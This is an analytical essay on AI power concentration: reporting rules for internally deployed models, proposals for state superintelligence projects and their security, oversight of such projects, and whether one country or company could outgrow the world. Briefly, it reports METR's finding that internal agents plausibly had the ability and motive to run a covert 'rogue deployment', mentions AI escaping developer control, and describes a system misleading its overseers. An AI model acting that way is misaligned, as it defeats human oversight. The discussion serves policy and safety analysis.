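California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both make the largest developers report on the risks of AI they use only internally. The European Union's rules are less clear on this point.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | A quarterly summary of catastrophic risks, to the Office of Emergency Services | A confidential summary of catastrophic risks every three months, to the Department of Financial Services | Under a code of practice, a report on how the developer has used the model and expects to use it |
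| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Models the firm never releases | The internal-use summaries cover them | The internal-use summaries cover them | Lawyers disagree |

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under both laws, the firm must explain in this framework how it reviews those risks before using a model extensively in-house and before releasing it.

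The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a report on a new model's uses and risks before or when it deploys the model, so a firm that keeps a model to itself never has to publish one. Officials receive risk summaries and may share them with other parts of government, but the public can't request them under the state's public-records law.

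Officials would also learn little from the summaries about the size of a firm's lead. The law defines a catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries or property damage, for example from a weapon the AI helped to build or an AI that escaped its developer's control. A fall in other companies' share prices does not count as damage, and the firm's growing wealth or influence does not count as a catastrophic risk. A careful assessment might still mention a sudden jump in ability, because a more capable system could be harder to control.

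The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of revenue even for the smallest of them. A fine that small would do little to deter a firm that expected to win the whole market.

New York has nevertheless begun preparing to enforce the law. On 10 November 2026 it opened a portal where developers must register before January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that SB 315 adds independent audits of whether developers comply, which would give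 outsiders a chance to check a firm's claims.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out the legal arguments for and against the EU's AI Act covering internal deployment, and treats the question as open. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the Act probably applies when a firm uses a system internally within the EU, but the limits remain untested. A firm that used its best system only in its American offices might not be covered.

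Charnock and colleagues propose that firms disclose the capabilities, uses and safeguards of their internally deployed models, along with the rules for staff. They count a model as internally deployed if the firm uses it for important work such as AI research or training other models, even if customers can also use it. The firm would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of AI changed significantly. It would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or independent testers.

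They give priority to four questions:

- How far do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards are in place?
- Which worrying behaviours does the firm watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- What share of the changes to the way it trains its best models does a human expert review?

Answers to the question about abilities would come closest to showing a hidden lead. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that firms report how much of the computing they use to run models internally goes to models doing this important work. Over time, that could help outsiders see a firm shifting its effort towards automated research even if it built no new data centres. They warn that publishing such a shift might make competitors hurry to do the same, so they suggest that firms give the figures to regulators in confidence if necessary.

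A firm can still leave things out of a report, and outsiders can't easily check what it says about a system they have never used. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial of a stronger check, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited step-by-step reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing. All four companies took part voluntarily, and a firm trying to hide its lead could refuse.

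## Could a state take over the project or run its own in secret?

A firm can refuse outside testers, but its own government can pass a law forcing it to admit them, or take over the project. A rich government could also build its own frontier system. Either way, the government would struggle to keep the methods secret and almost certainly couldn't hide a large new data centre, though it might be able to hide what went on inside.

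### From prediction to proposal

The investor Ian Hogarth, in *AI Nationalism* (2018), predicted that rapid progress in machine learning would push governments into an arms race. He listed nine things a state can do to get ahead in AI, starting with the most common, research grants, and ending with nationalising companies. He expected governments to make much more use of the later measures, which include blocking foreign takeovers and partnerships, within a few years. His main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million, and he asked whether Britain should buy it back. Hogarth didn't welcome all of this, and he hoped AI would eventually become a global public good.

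*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, explains why a state might badly want to reach superintelligence first. In the Gulf War, a coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting, with 292 coalition deaths. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to have that lead, and expects China to compete by building power stations faster and stealing American algorithms.

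In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Five months later, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the American company Gladstone AI published the most detailed study of how to run one, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They want the United States to prepare for such a project, and they openly discuss how badly it could go.

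### What the Gladstone investigation found

Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers and executives, special-forces veterans, former state hackers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with former special-forces and intelligence staff, who looked for ways to attack it.

The visitors found a way to attack a $2 billion site. The site's head of security estimated that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put it out of action for at least six months. Preventing the attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Harris and Harris withhold the method at their sources' request.

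Many parts of a data centre also come from places where a rival could tamper with them. Most of the transformer substations that supply the power contain Chinese components. A single Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the small controller chips that monitor servers. These chips keep running when the server is switched off and can read its most basic software, so a spy who got into one could observe the server closely.

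Security at the AI companies was no better. A former OpenAI researcher said that two flaws, both left unfixed for months, would together have let someone copy out the weights of the company's most valuable model unnoticed. Guarding the weights also would not stop ideas from leaking. Other researchers said that one good idea about algorithms, which an expert could explain to another in ten minutes, might make training ten times as efficient.

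Harris and Harris conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and that the United States has no real lead until it secures them. Readers can't check much of this, because most of the witnesses are anonymous and long passages of the published text are blacked out. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with most tests of 2026, in which the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap should have been smaller if Chinese developers already had every American secret. A shortage of chips could explain part of it, but theft has probably helped Chinese developers less than Harris and Harris imply.

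### What a secure project would need

Harris and Harris take their security standard from a scale that RAND researchers published in 2024. A site at level 4 should withstand most ordinary operations by the world's best state hackers. A superintelligence project would need level 5, which should withstand those hackers' top-priority operations.

At that level, staff would keep the model's weights on a completely isolated network and routinely inspect every device. The hardware would have to come from American or other highly trusted suppliers, and intelligence agencies would help design the chips. The servers would need to be well away from the walls, because an eavesdropper can learn a lot from the signals they give off. Harris and Harris saw a demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption alone.

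One security expert estimated that the companies would need at least 18 months to two years to reach even level 4. Level 5 would almost certainly require new buildings, preferably on open land far from any city.

The staff would be harder to secure than the buildings. The project would have to examine their families and travel histories, monitor their communications and inspect their phones. A senior researcher at one leading lab said well over half of the lab's researchers were born abroad, so strict vetting could exclude many of the people the project most needed. Harris and Harris worry particularly about researchers with relatives in China, whom the Chinese government could threaten. They suggest a faster clearance process and a larger version of the scheme that lets American national laboratories employ foreigners.

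Good defences would not be enough, in their view. The project would also have to disrupt its rivals' work from the start.

All this would take time that the United States may not have. If the new rules slowed American research by a third for 18 months, the country would lose six months of progress, which is most or all of its lead over China. The delay might be worthwhile if China would otherwise steal everything, but not if it is stealing little. The case for a locked-down project therefore depends heavily on a claim about Chinese theft that readers can't check.

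### Degrees of state control

A government can control a great deal without owning anything.

| Degree of control | What the government gains | What the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and priority access | Use of the models, perhaps before other customers | Its models, its plans and its right to sell to others |
| Oversight | Reports, inspections and tests, and perhaps a veto over releases | Ownership and most decisions about research |
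| Direction | A say in what the firm builds, whom it hires and who may use the result | Ownership, profits and daily management |
| Ownership | The models, the hardware and the final decision on everything | Nothing, unless it stays on as a contractor |

Contracts alone don't give a state exclusive use of a capability, because the firm can sell the same thing to others or stop selling to the government. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's work for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Oversight lets officials know how far ahead a firm is but doesn't let them use that lead. Direction is the lowest degree of state control that could give a state exclusive use of superintelligence, because officials then decide who may use the system and it hardly matters that private shareholders still own it.

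Harris and Harris favour a project that AI companies build and the government directs, because most of the energy, defence and national-security specialists they spoke to, including some inside the government, thought officials would be bad at running such a fast-moving project from day to day. The Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers and nuclear security, would supervise the companies, closely watching security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

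Harris and Harris doubt that Congress would pay the full cost of a project this large before a frightening demonstration of what AI can do. Public money would pay for security and oversight, while private investors would fund most of the rest and earn their return from models that the project judged safe to sell. So even a state project might have to share some of what it built.

#### Where the United States and China stand

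The United States was still near the top of the table in autumn 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump signed an executive order the same day telling government agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. An American official who mentions superintelligence may therefore mean existing AI, such as a chatbot.

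On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in AI, which gives it until about the beginning of February 2027 if the period runs from the announcement.

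Its charter also covers how companies report breaches and hacks, and how agencies could use their existing powers to respond better, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force's remit is to coordinate and advise, which falls short of a state project, and Trump has argued that too much oversight would weaken the country against China. But the force brings together the intelligence and defence officials whom a state project would need. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", which is also the usual argument for such a project.

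China's government has more ways to direct companies it doesn't own. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports because they knew things that might be state secrets. Local governments reportedly called headhunters who had tried to hire DeepSeek's staff and told them to stop. Investors who wanted to meet the company had to go through the provincial Communist Party committee first.

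China also announced a trillion-yuan investment in AI infrastructure in January 2025. Harris and Harris think the investment could be a first step towards a national superintelligence project, and put it at 275 billion dollars after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. At the ordinary exchange rate it is about 137 billion, which is a better guide to what the money can buy abroad. The adjusted figure is more useful for spending inside China, such as on buildings and engineers' time.

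The investment and the passports don't show that China is trying to keep superintelligence to itself. Chinese developers have let anyone download nearly all their leading models, and a government with that aim would probably forbid this. A sudden end to these releases would be a better warning sign than another large investment.

### How far the Manhattan Project comparison holds

The Manhattan Project grew from nothing in 1941 to more than 100,000 workers within three years and cost about $25 billion in 2016 dollars, according to Hogarth. He uses it to show that governments are slow to start but can then move very fast.

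An AI project would cost much more than the Manhattan Project did. Harris and Harris cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend 300 billion dollars on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. Adjusted for inflation, that is about nine times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project. It is also almost a fifth of what Congress can freely allocate in a year. A secure state project would cost significantly more.

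In 2018 Hogarth wrote that Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada might compete with the United States and China. That was plausible then because the leading companies were spending only hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. At today's prices, only the two largest economies could easily afford a frontier project alone, and smaller countries would have to join an alliance.

The American government paid for the atomic bomb and owned it from the start, whereas private companies already own the leading AI models, and their investors expect to be paid. A government could seize the weights and data centres in a day, but it couldn't make the researchers do good work. Hogarth estimated in 2018 that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the most advanced AI research, and he compared them with the few physicists who could have designed an atomic bomb. Harris and Harris expect many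 of today's researchers to put up with remote sites and surveillance because they regard superintelligence as a calling. If they refused, the state would own an excellent model but might not be able to build the next one.

An American project would also depend on foreign factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, joins processors to their memory in a step called packaging, and in early 2025 it did nearly all of this in Taiwan. Harris and Harris calculate that if TSMC's Arizona factory made only parts for the H100, a widely used AI chip, it could make enough for 11.5 million a year. A very large project, drawing three to five gigawatts, would need about two million H100s.

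So the United States could feasibly make the processors itself, but packaging them would be harder. The American company Intel could package about 3.6 million H100s a year, much of that in North America, so two million would take about seven months. However, the memory chips might still come from South Korea, and the machines that print the processors need a full-time team from their Dutch manufacturer to keep them working. The United States could probably stockpile enough chips for one project, but if it cut out its allies for long, it would lose the means to build the next one.

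China can expand its power supply quickly, but its chips are weaker. It makes much of the world's electrical equipment, and over a decade it added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. *Situational Awareness* estimated in 2024 that Huawei's best AI chip delivered only a third to a half as much performance per dollar as an equivalent Nvidia chip.

### Could a large training effort stay hidden?

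The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the American public, though not from Soviet spies. An AI project would be easier to notice from the outside.

Everyone Harris and Harris asked, including people at the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy, agreed that a superintelligence project couldn't hide its energy use. A project using three to five gigawatts would draw as much power as two to three million American homes. New generators and transformers take months or years to arrive, and some come from China, where the manufacturers would know who had ordered them. Local planning records could reveal more. Splitting the work among several smaller sites would make each one less conspicuous, but intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that the cables between the sites would be too easy to attack.

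Even a government as secretive as China's has trouble hiding large buildings. Foreign newspapers have reported that it is building an underground military headquarters big enough to hold ten Pentagons.

These are strong reasons to think nobody could hide a new site of that size. But a government, like a firm, might be able to do the work in existing data centres. Harris and Harris themselves say that if superintelligence arrived within about two years of their report, the United States would probably already have enough chips to train it.

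A government that quietly took over part of a company's computing would still leave traces. For example, well-known researchers would stop publishing and attending conferences. But a state, unlike a firm, can classify the work, prosecute people who talk about it and order suppliers to keep quiet. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers didn't know what they were making, and automation would reduce the number of people who needed to know.

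The two sides are partly talking about different secrets. A state almost certainly can't hide a data centre the size of a power station, but it might hide for some months that the AI in an ordinary-looking one had stopped serving customers and started designing its own successor. That would be long enough in a very fast takeoff, but if the takeoff lasted several years, the state would find it hard to explain the missing products and people. Spies could also expose the project at any time. If spies have penetrated the laboratories as badly as Harris and Harris believe, a rival government might learn of the project before most of the country's own legislature did.

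### Who would be in charge?

People who seize power usually need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep paying taxes. AI could remove each of these checks on their power. *Situational Awareness* describes a dictator whose robot police and soldiers obey perfectly, so that neither a coup nor a popular revolt could succeed. Harris and Harris add that a ruler whose revenue came from an automated economy would no longer need the population to work.

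They think this is a danger in democracies too. An American official appointed for four years to oversee a superintelligence project might end up with more power than any leader in history. He might not need an army at first, because he could use the system to mislead or persuade the people supervising him. Someone lower down could launch a crippling cyberattack from a single computer without anyone else's approval.

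In a state project, as in a firm, secrecy leaves fewer people who could object, and automation reduces the number further. One researcher told Harris and Harris that a single executive might eventually be the only person at OpenAI with access to its most advanced work.

One proposal for preventing this is modeled on the chain of command for nuclear weapons, which has to be quick and secure while still answering to elected leaders. Major decisions would need the approval of several people with different responsibilities. Nobody would be allowed to use a highly persuasive system alone. The overseers could stop the work, and they would talk directly to the researchers instead of relying on what the project's leaders chose to tell them.

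Missile controls are only a partial model for overseeing a general AI system, because a missile officer chooses little more than where to aim and whether to fire, while someone using the AI can ask it for anything. Overseers would therefore have to judge requests of every kind. Harris and Harris admit that nobody has experience designing oversight for a project like this, and they want the rules in place long before anyone needs them.

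State ownership also removes an outside check. A government can investigate a firm whose executives are abusing their position. If the government owns the project, the people with the strongest powers to investigate may be the ones giving the orders. Congress and the courts could still intervene if they knew what was going on.

A government in a hurry might skip the usual checks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to respond to the arrival of AGI. Some thought AGI would give whoever had it first a lasting advantage, and they wanted the government to act more aggressively, in ways that would bypass its normal procedures. The exercises can't show what real officials would do, but they suggest that people who believe one state or firm could keep superintelligence to itself may be more willing to give up the safeguards against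 that.

The most extreme version of a takeover is still some way off, because it needs robots that can replace soldiers and police. Until a project has those robots, its leaders depend on human troops, technicians and power-station staff, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. An early system might help a small group win an election or blackmail its opponents, but keeping power against a hostile country would be harder.

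#### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, examine how the world order could change if one actor develops AGI or many do. They reviewed earlier research, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers. Each of their eight scenarios combines a degree of centralisation with an outcome.

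| Outcome | Many actors develop AGI | One actor develops AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| America's rivals gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Centralised development could give either the United States or an adversary a large advantage over everyone else. If many developers build AGI, countries might end up governing it together, or non-state groups might become powerful enough to destabilise the world.

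Pavel and colleagues chose these futures for their impact, not their likelihood, so we can't infer the odds from the even spread of good and bad outcomes. The comparison does show that a centralised project is a bigger gamble for the country that starts it. If the United States gathered its best researchers, chips and models in one place, it might pull further ahead, but it would also give a rival one obvious target. Harris and Harris would rather take that risk, because they think one well-guarded site is safer than several badly guarded ones.

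## Could one country or company outgrow everyone else?

A state with the first superintelligence might be able to dominate the world without attacking anyone. If its economy grew much faster than all the others for long enough, it would produce almost everything, and its rivals would have few resources left to resist it. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). His tentative best guess is that the country leading in AI could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-organised effort to keep its technology from spreading. His analysis leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

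### Why a bigger economy might pull away

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. American output is about eight times Britain's, and if both double in the next 30 years, the ratio will be the same. Countries that grow exponentially at the same rate get richer, but their relative size does not change.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do nearly all work, physical as well as mental. Today a country that gets richer can buy more machines, but it can't quickly add more workers. After full automation it could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

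Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the growth rate equals k times current output, so the bigger economy always grows faster. Suppose country A starts with an output of 25 and country B with 20, and k is 0.002. A then grows at 5% a year to begin with, and B at 4%.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A as a multiple of B |
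|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 50 | 33 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 19 | 500 | 83 | 6 |

B follows the same path as A, five years later. It takes five years to reach A's starting output of 25, and it reaches 100 in year 20. Kokotajlo's two cars on the slip road also stay a fixed time apart while the distance between them grows.

The equation gives A infinite output in year 20, so it must stop holding before then. Davidson's argument only requires growth to become very fast before it levels off. At today's 3% growth, a country with an economy 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If it were still 14 years ahead when output was doubling every two years, it would be seven doublings ahead. Its output would then be 128 times its rival's, or more than 99% of the two countries' combined output.

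Dominance might come sooner than that. The notes to a Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggest that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, since output has historically taken about that long to double, and that this might be enough for military dominance. But by the same reckoning, the United States, with eight times Britain's output, should be 90 years ahead of it, and it is not. A lead in output indicates a lead in technology only if it comes from better machines rather than more people. Nuclear weapons also let a small economy deter a much larger one.

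Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, collects forecasts of AI's effect on economic output. They range from about 1% more output after ten years to 45% more. Even the highest forecast would add less than four percentage points to annual growth.

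These forecasts assume that AI replaces only part of human labour, so they concern a weaker technology than Davidson's and don't refute him. The exception in the collection is a model that Robin Hanson published in 2001, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by at least 45% a year. This model supports Davidson only in part, because steady growth of 45% is still exponential. A country with a quarter of world output that began growing at that rate two years before everyone else would raise its share to about 40%, but the share would stop rising once the others were growing equally fast. To keep pulling ahead, the country would need its growth to keep accelerating.

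### More than half the world

The two-country example leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single large economy, so the biggest trading bloc should pull ahead, even if the biggest country is outside it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else carried on, its share would fall below 5% in six years, assuming that k is again 0.002 and everyone has the same AI. The rest of the world would grow from 75 to 750, and the United States from 25 to 36.

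A leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else without trading. Once it has that much, it can also trade on its own terms, because it would still outgrow the others if it refused to trade. A country with a quarter of world output can't credibly threaten to stop trading. Davidson notes that a century of trade has not given the United States a majority of world output.

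He thinks AI itself might let one country outgrow everyone else. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1% to 8%. The United States now produces one dollar for every three produced by the rest of the world. If its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would produce eight dollars for every three, or about 73% of world output. With the same relative growth, China would go from about a fifth to two-thirds.

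The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is weaker than it looks. Britain's rise took four centuries, and even after leading the world into industrialization, it produced only about a twelfth of world output. Its share grew by seven percentage points, whereas the United States' share would have to grow by 47. The history shows that a small technological lead can greatly change a country's place in the world, but no country has ever used one to reach a majority of world output.

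An alliance would start with a much larger share than any one country. Davidson counts the United States at 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%, for a total of 50.5%. On these figures, the alliance would lose its majority if even Australia left. South Korea and Taiwan, which he doesn't count, would make the majority slightly larger.

### Doing without suppliers

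No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading with other countries tomorrow, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, has learned over decades. Davidson accepts that a sudden break would do great economic damage, and supposes for the sake of argument that it would cut every country's output to a third. If the United States had 60% of world output before the break, it would still have 60% afterwards and could then outgrow the rest.

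That result depends on everyone losing the same share of their output. If American output fell to a third of its level and everyone else's fell only to a half, the two would be equal and the United States would no longer have a majority. A leader that relies on a few irreplaceable suppliers could easily lose a larger share than everyone else.

Davidson also argues that the loss wouldn't last long. After shrinking to a third of its size, an economy that doubles every year would recover in about 19 months, and one that doubles every week would recover in 11 days. But in his equation the growth rate depends on output, so an economy cut to a third of its size grows at a third of the rate. Recovery would therefore take longer than this, and rivals that had lost less would grow faster in the meantime.

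He thinks a gradual separation is more likely. The leader would build up its own chip industry and other essential supplies over some years, growing a little more slowly than it could have but never shrinking. A government that directed its AI companies could plan for this. Without that direction, companies would probably keep buying from the cheapest supplier.

### Why copying is the biggest obstacle

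Davidson is least sure of his argument about diffusion, the spread of discoveries to other countries. Japan and South Korea grew quickly by copying what others had discovered, and by 2022 their output per person was within about a tenth of America's.

AI methods leak in the same ways that have kept recent leads short, and physical products may be even harder to protect. If a company sells robots abroad, a competitor can buy one and take it apart. To protect its lead, the leading country would have to stop its own firms from making many profitable sales. Each sale benefits the seller and the buyer, but it also helps others in the buyer's country learn how to make the product. The seller has no reason to care about that, so only the government would step in.

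A ban would also give up much of the value of advanced AI. Davidson considers a case where American companies have superintelligent systems but most of the world's factories, machines and skilled manual workers are in other countries. American AI could tell workers in Germany how to use their existing factories to make new kinds of robots. Those robots would then build more robots there. Each generation of robots would start out spread across the world because the previous one was.

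Who would profit depends on how many companies sell the AI. A single American seller could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gains, but if several companies competed, the German factory owners might keep most of them. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, where engineers could study them and the government could tax what they made. If the American government banned such sales, its AI companies would lose a lot of money and perhaps lose their foreign customers to Chinese companies, which could offer a substitute.

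For these reasons Davidson expects a lot of diffusion unless someone tries very hard to prevent it. He can think of two groups that might. One is a small faction that has seized power in the leading country and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy, so it could block any sale it disliked. The other is an American-led alliance that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries. It could extend the export controls that already limit China's access to advanced chips, while freely allowing AI into the factories of members such as Germany.

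An alliance has two advantages over a single country. It is already near the majority it needs, and it loses less trade by shutting out everyone else. But it would have to keep its secrets safe in every member state.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo thought Davidson had overestimated diffusion and repeated his 2019 point that leaks don't speed up along with the technology. If a leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, a foreign company might still need months to copy a new machine, and by then the machine would be obsolete.

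Davidson objected that the copiers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, since a copier has a finished product to learn from. But he was imagining followers with somewhat weaker AI, or with AI bought from the leader, while Kokotajlo was imagining a leader with superintelligence and nobody else close.

In Kokotajlo's version, the leading company keeps its best AI and physical technology in house. It sells the second-best, and anything its rivals can make is far worse than either. A German company, for example, can have plenty of money and still be unable to buy what it would need to catch up. The leader earns money from products such as medicines, software and films, and spends it on raw materials and labour for its own automated economy.

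Kokotajlo compared factories on German soil to the factories, mines and railways that European colonisers built in Africa, India and the Americas, where the local people did not become the equals of the owners.

Davidson partly conceded the point. He estimated that if takeoff were as fast as in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. A follower would then probably copy the leader's advances too slowly to keep up. But he expects improvements in software to run out at some point, after which the follower would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If it took many more years to fill the world with robots and factories, the follower would have time to catch up in industry.

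Kokotajlo expects the two stages to overlap. He thinks that by the time a rival closed a six-month gap in AI, the leader would already own more than half of the machinery that mattered for further growth, and might also have used its lead to slow the rival down. He suggested that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead. He withdrew that suggestion after assuming Israel had about 5% of the world's computing power, because the United States, with more than ten times as much, would catch up too quickly.

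Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about companies like ASML. Davidson thought ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the second-placed company. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could hire away ASML's staff, buy its suppliers' parts or take over the whole company. Davidson still thought that replacing ASML would take many months, since its factories contain years of its suppliers' output.

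Kokotajlo's reply is persuasive if the lead lasts six months at a hundredfold speed. His earlier correction implies that this requires the leader to make nearly all its own discoveries. An American state project that combined the country's developers would come closer to meeting these conditions than any one of them alone, because its nearest rival would be further behind.

### Would the winners stay together?

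If an alliance did gather more than half of world output and outgrow the rest, its members would then have to worry about one another. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of the world economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson doubts that this would stop them. Some would take the risk, as people who join coups do. Members might use AI to make promises they couldn't break. If a shared belief such as democracy held the bloc together, a smaller group would be unlikely to find an equally strong cause that excluded the rest. A single country faces the least risk of splitting, because its government can stop one part of the economy from breaking away.

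The promises would matter because some of the allies he lists could outgrow the others. The bloc has 50.5% of world output, and the United States alone accounts for just under half of that. Together with Britain, it would have 55% of the bloc's output, enough to then outgrow the European Union and Japan.

Even a country that had outgrown everyone might not stay ahead. Once it had little left to discover, its growth would slow and the others could catch up. Davidson thinks expanding into space could keep it ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected the rest would have vastly more energy than one that stayed on Earth.

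If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it would keep that share even after other countries learned to make equally good machines. Those countries would have only the remaining tenth of the energy and materials. A temporary lead in technology could therefore become a lasting lead in resources. RAND has a formal model of another way a lead could become permanent, through economic feedback alone.

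It is less clear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim nearly everything in space. Other countries would see what was at stake and try to claim their own shares or stop the leader from launching. Davidson leaves the question open. If each country could claim only in proportion to its output, expanding into space would lock in the lead of a country that was already dominant, but it couldn't make a country dominant in the first place.

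### Could a company do it?

Outgrowing the rest of the world would be harder for a company than for a country, because a company starts with almost none of the world's physical wealth. Davidson considers it unlikely that a company could do this, but "surprisingly plausible".

A company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might automate its research before anyone else, use the resulting lead to attract investment, and buy up most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its competitors. Since AI would soon do far more thinking than people do, the company would control nearly all the world's mental work for as long as the monopoly lasted.

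A company with a lead in AI would have to turn that lead into factories, robots and power stations. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output. The company couldn't simply buy more than half of it, because even $1 trillion a year, more than the American government spends on physical capital, would make little difference. It would need machines that build copies of themselves, and they would have to multiply before a rival matched its AI.

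Davidson generously gives the company $1 trillion of such machines and nine months. The result depends almost entirely on how fast they double.

| Doubling time | The company's machines after nine months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion |
| 2 months | about $23 trillion |
| 6 months | about $2.8 trillion |
| 1 year | about $1.7 trillion |

Only monthly doubling gets the company past $400 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would need more than eight and a half years to get there, even if nobody else built anything.

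Davidson's estimate of the actual speed, about one doubling a year, comes from *The industrial explosion*. The paper describes three stages of growth after AI can do all mental work. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots replace the human workers, and fully automatic factories make more robots and factories. The third depends on nanotechnology, machines that build things on a very small scale.

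According to *The industrial explosion*, the first stage alone might raise output about tenfold within a few years. Workers would be about twice as productive, organisations would be run about three times better, and twice as many people would do manual work. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The essay tentatively estimates that with today's physical technology but unlimited AI labour, the next doublings might each take around a year. The company in the example would need its machines to multiply twelve times faster than that.

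The last months would be the hardest. In the ninth month, the company would have to add $256 trillion of machines, worth more than two and a half years of today's world output. These machines would need metal, energy and land, and others would own many of the mines and much of the land.

Davidson later revised the example in the company's favour. He had used the doubling time that robots might have just after AGI, but he now thinks the better starting point is the end of a software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be far more capable and would have had longer to experiment with robots. He described a company with a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that take a month to double at first and less time after that. It would need between ten and eleven doublings in the six months, an average of one every 17 days. He still bet against the company, though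 less confidently than before.

A company could limit diffusion more easily than a country could, because its managers can refuse any sale that would help a rival, while a government has to restrain thousands of businesses that each want to sell. But the company would be building an industrial base that could supply an army, on the territory of a government that could see it happening. It would have to hold off antitrust cases and national-security orders for as long as the doubling went on. A state project, or a company working under state direction, would avoid most of that opposition and keep much of a single company's coordination, so it is a more plausible candidate than a private firm acting alone.

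### Countries without frontier AI

AI could leave many countries far behind even if no single country produces most of the world's output. For centuries most economies grew at about the same slow rate. Then the countries that industrialised grew much faster than the rest, in what historians call the Great Divergence. The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second one. A second divergence would reverse the trend of the past 25 years, in which many developing countries have grown faster than the richest.

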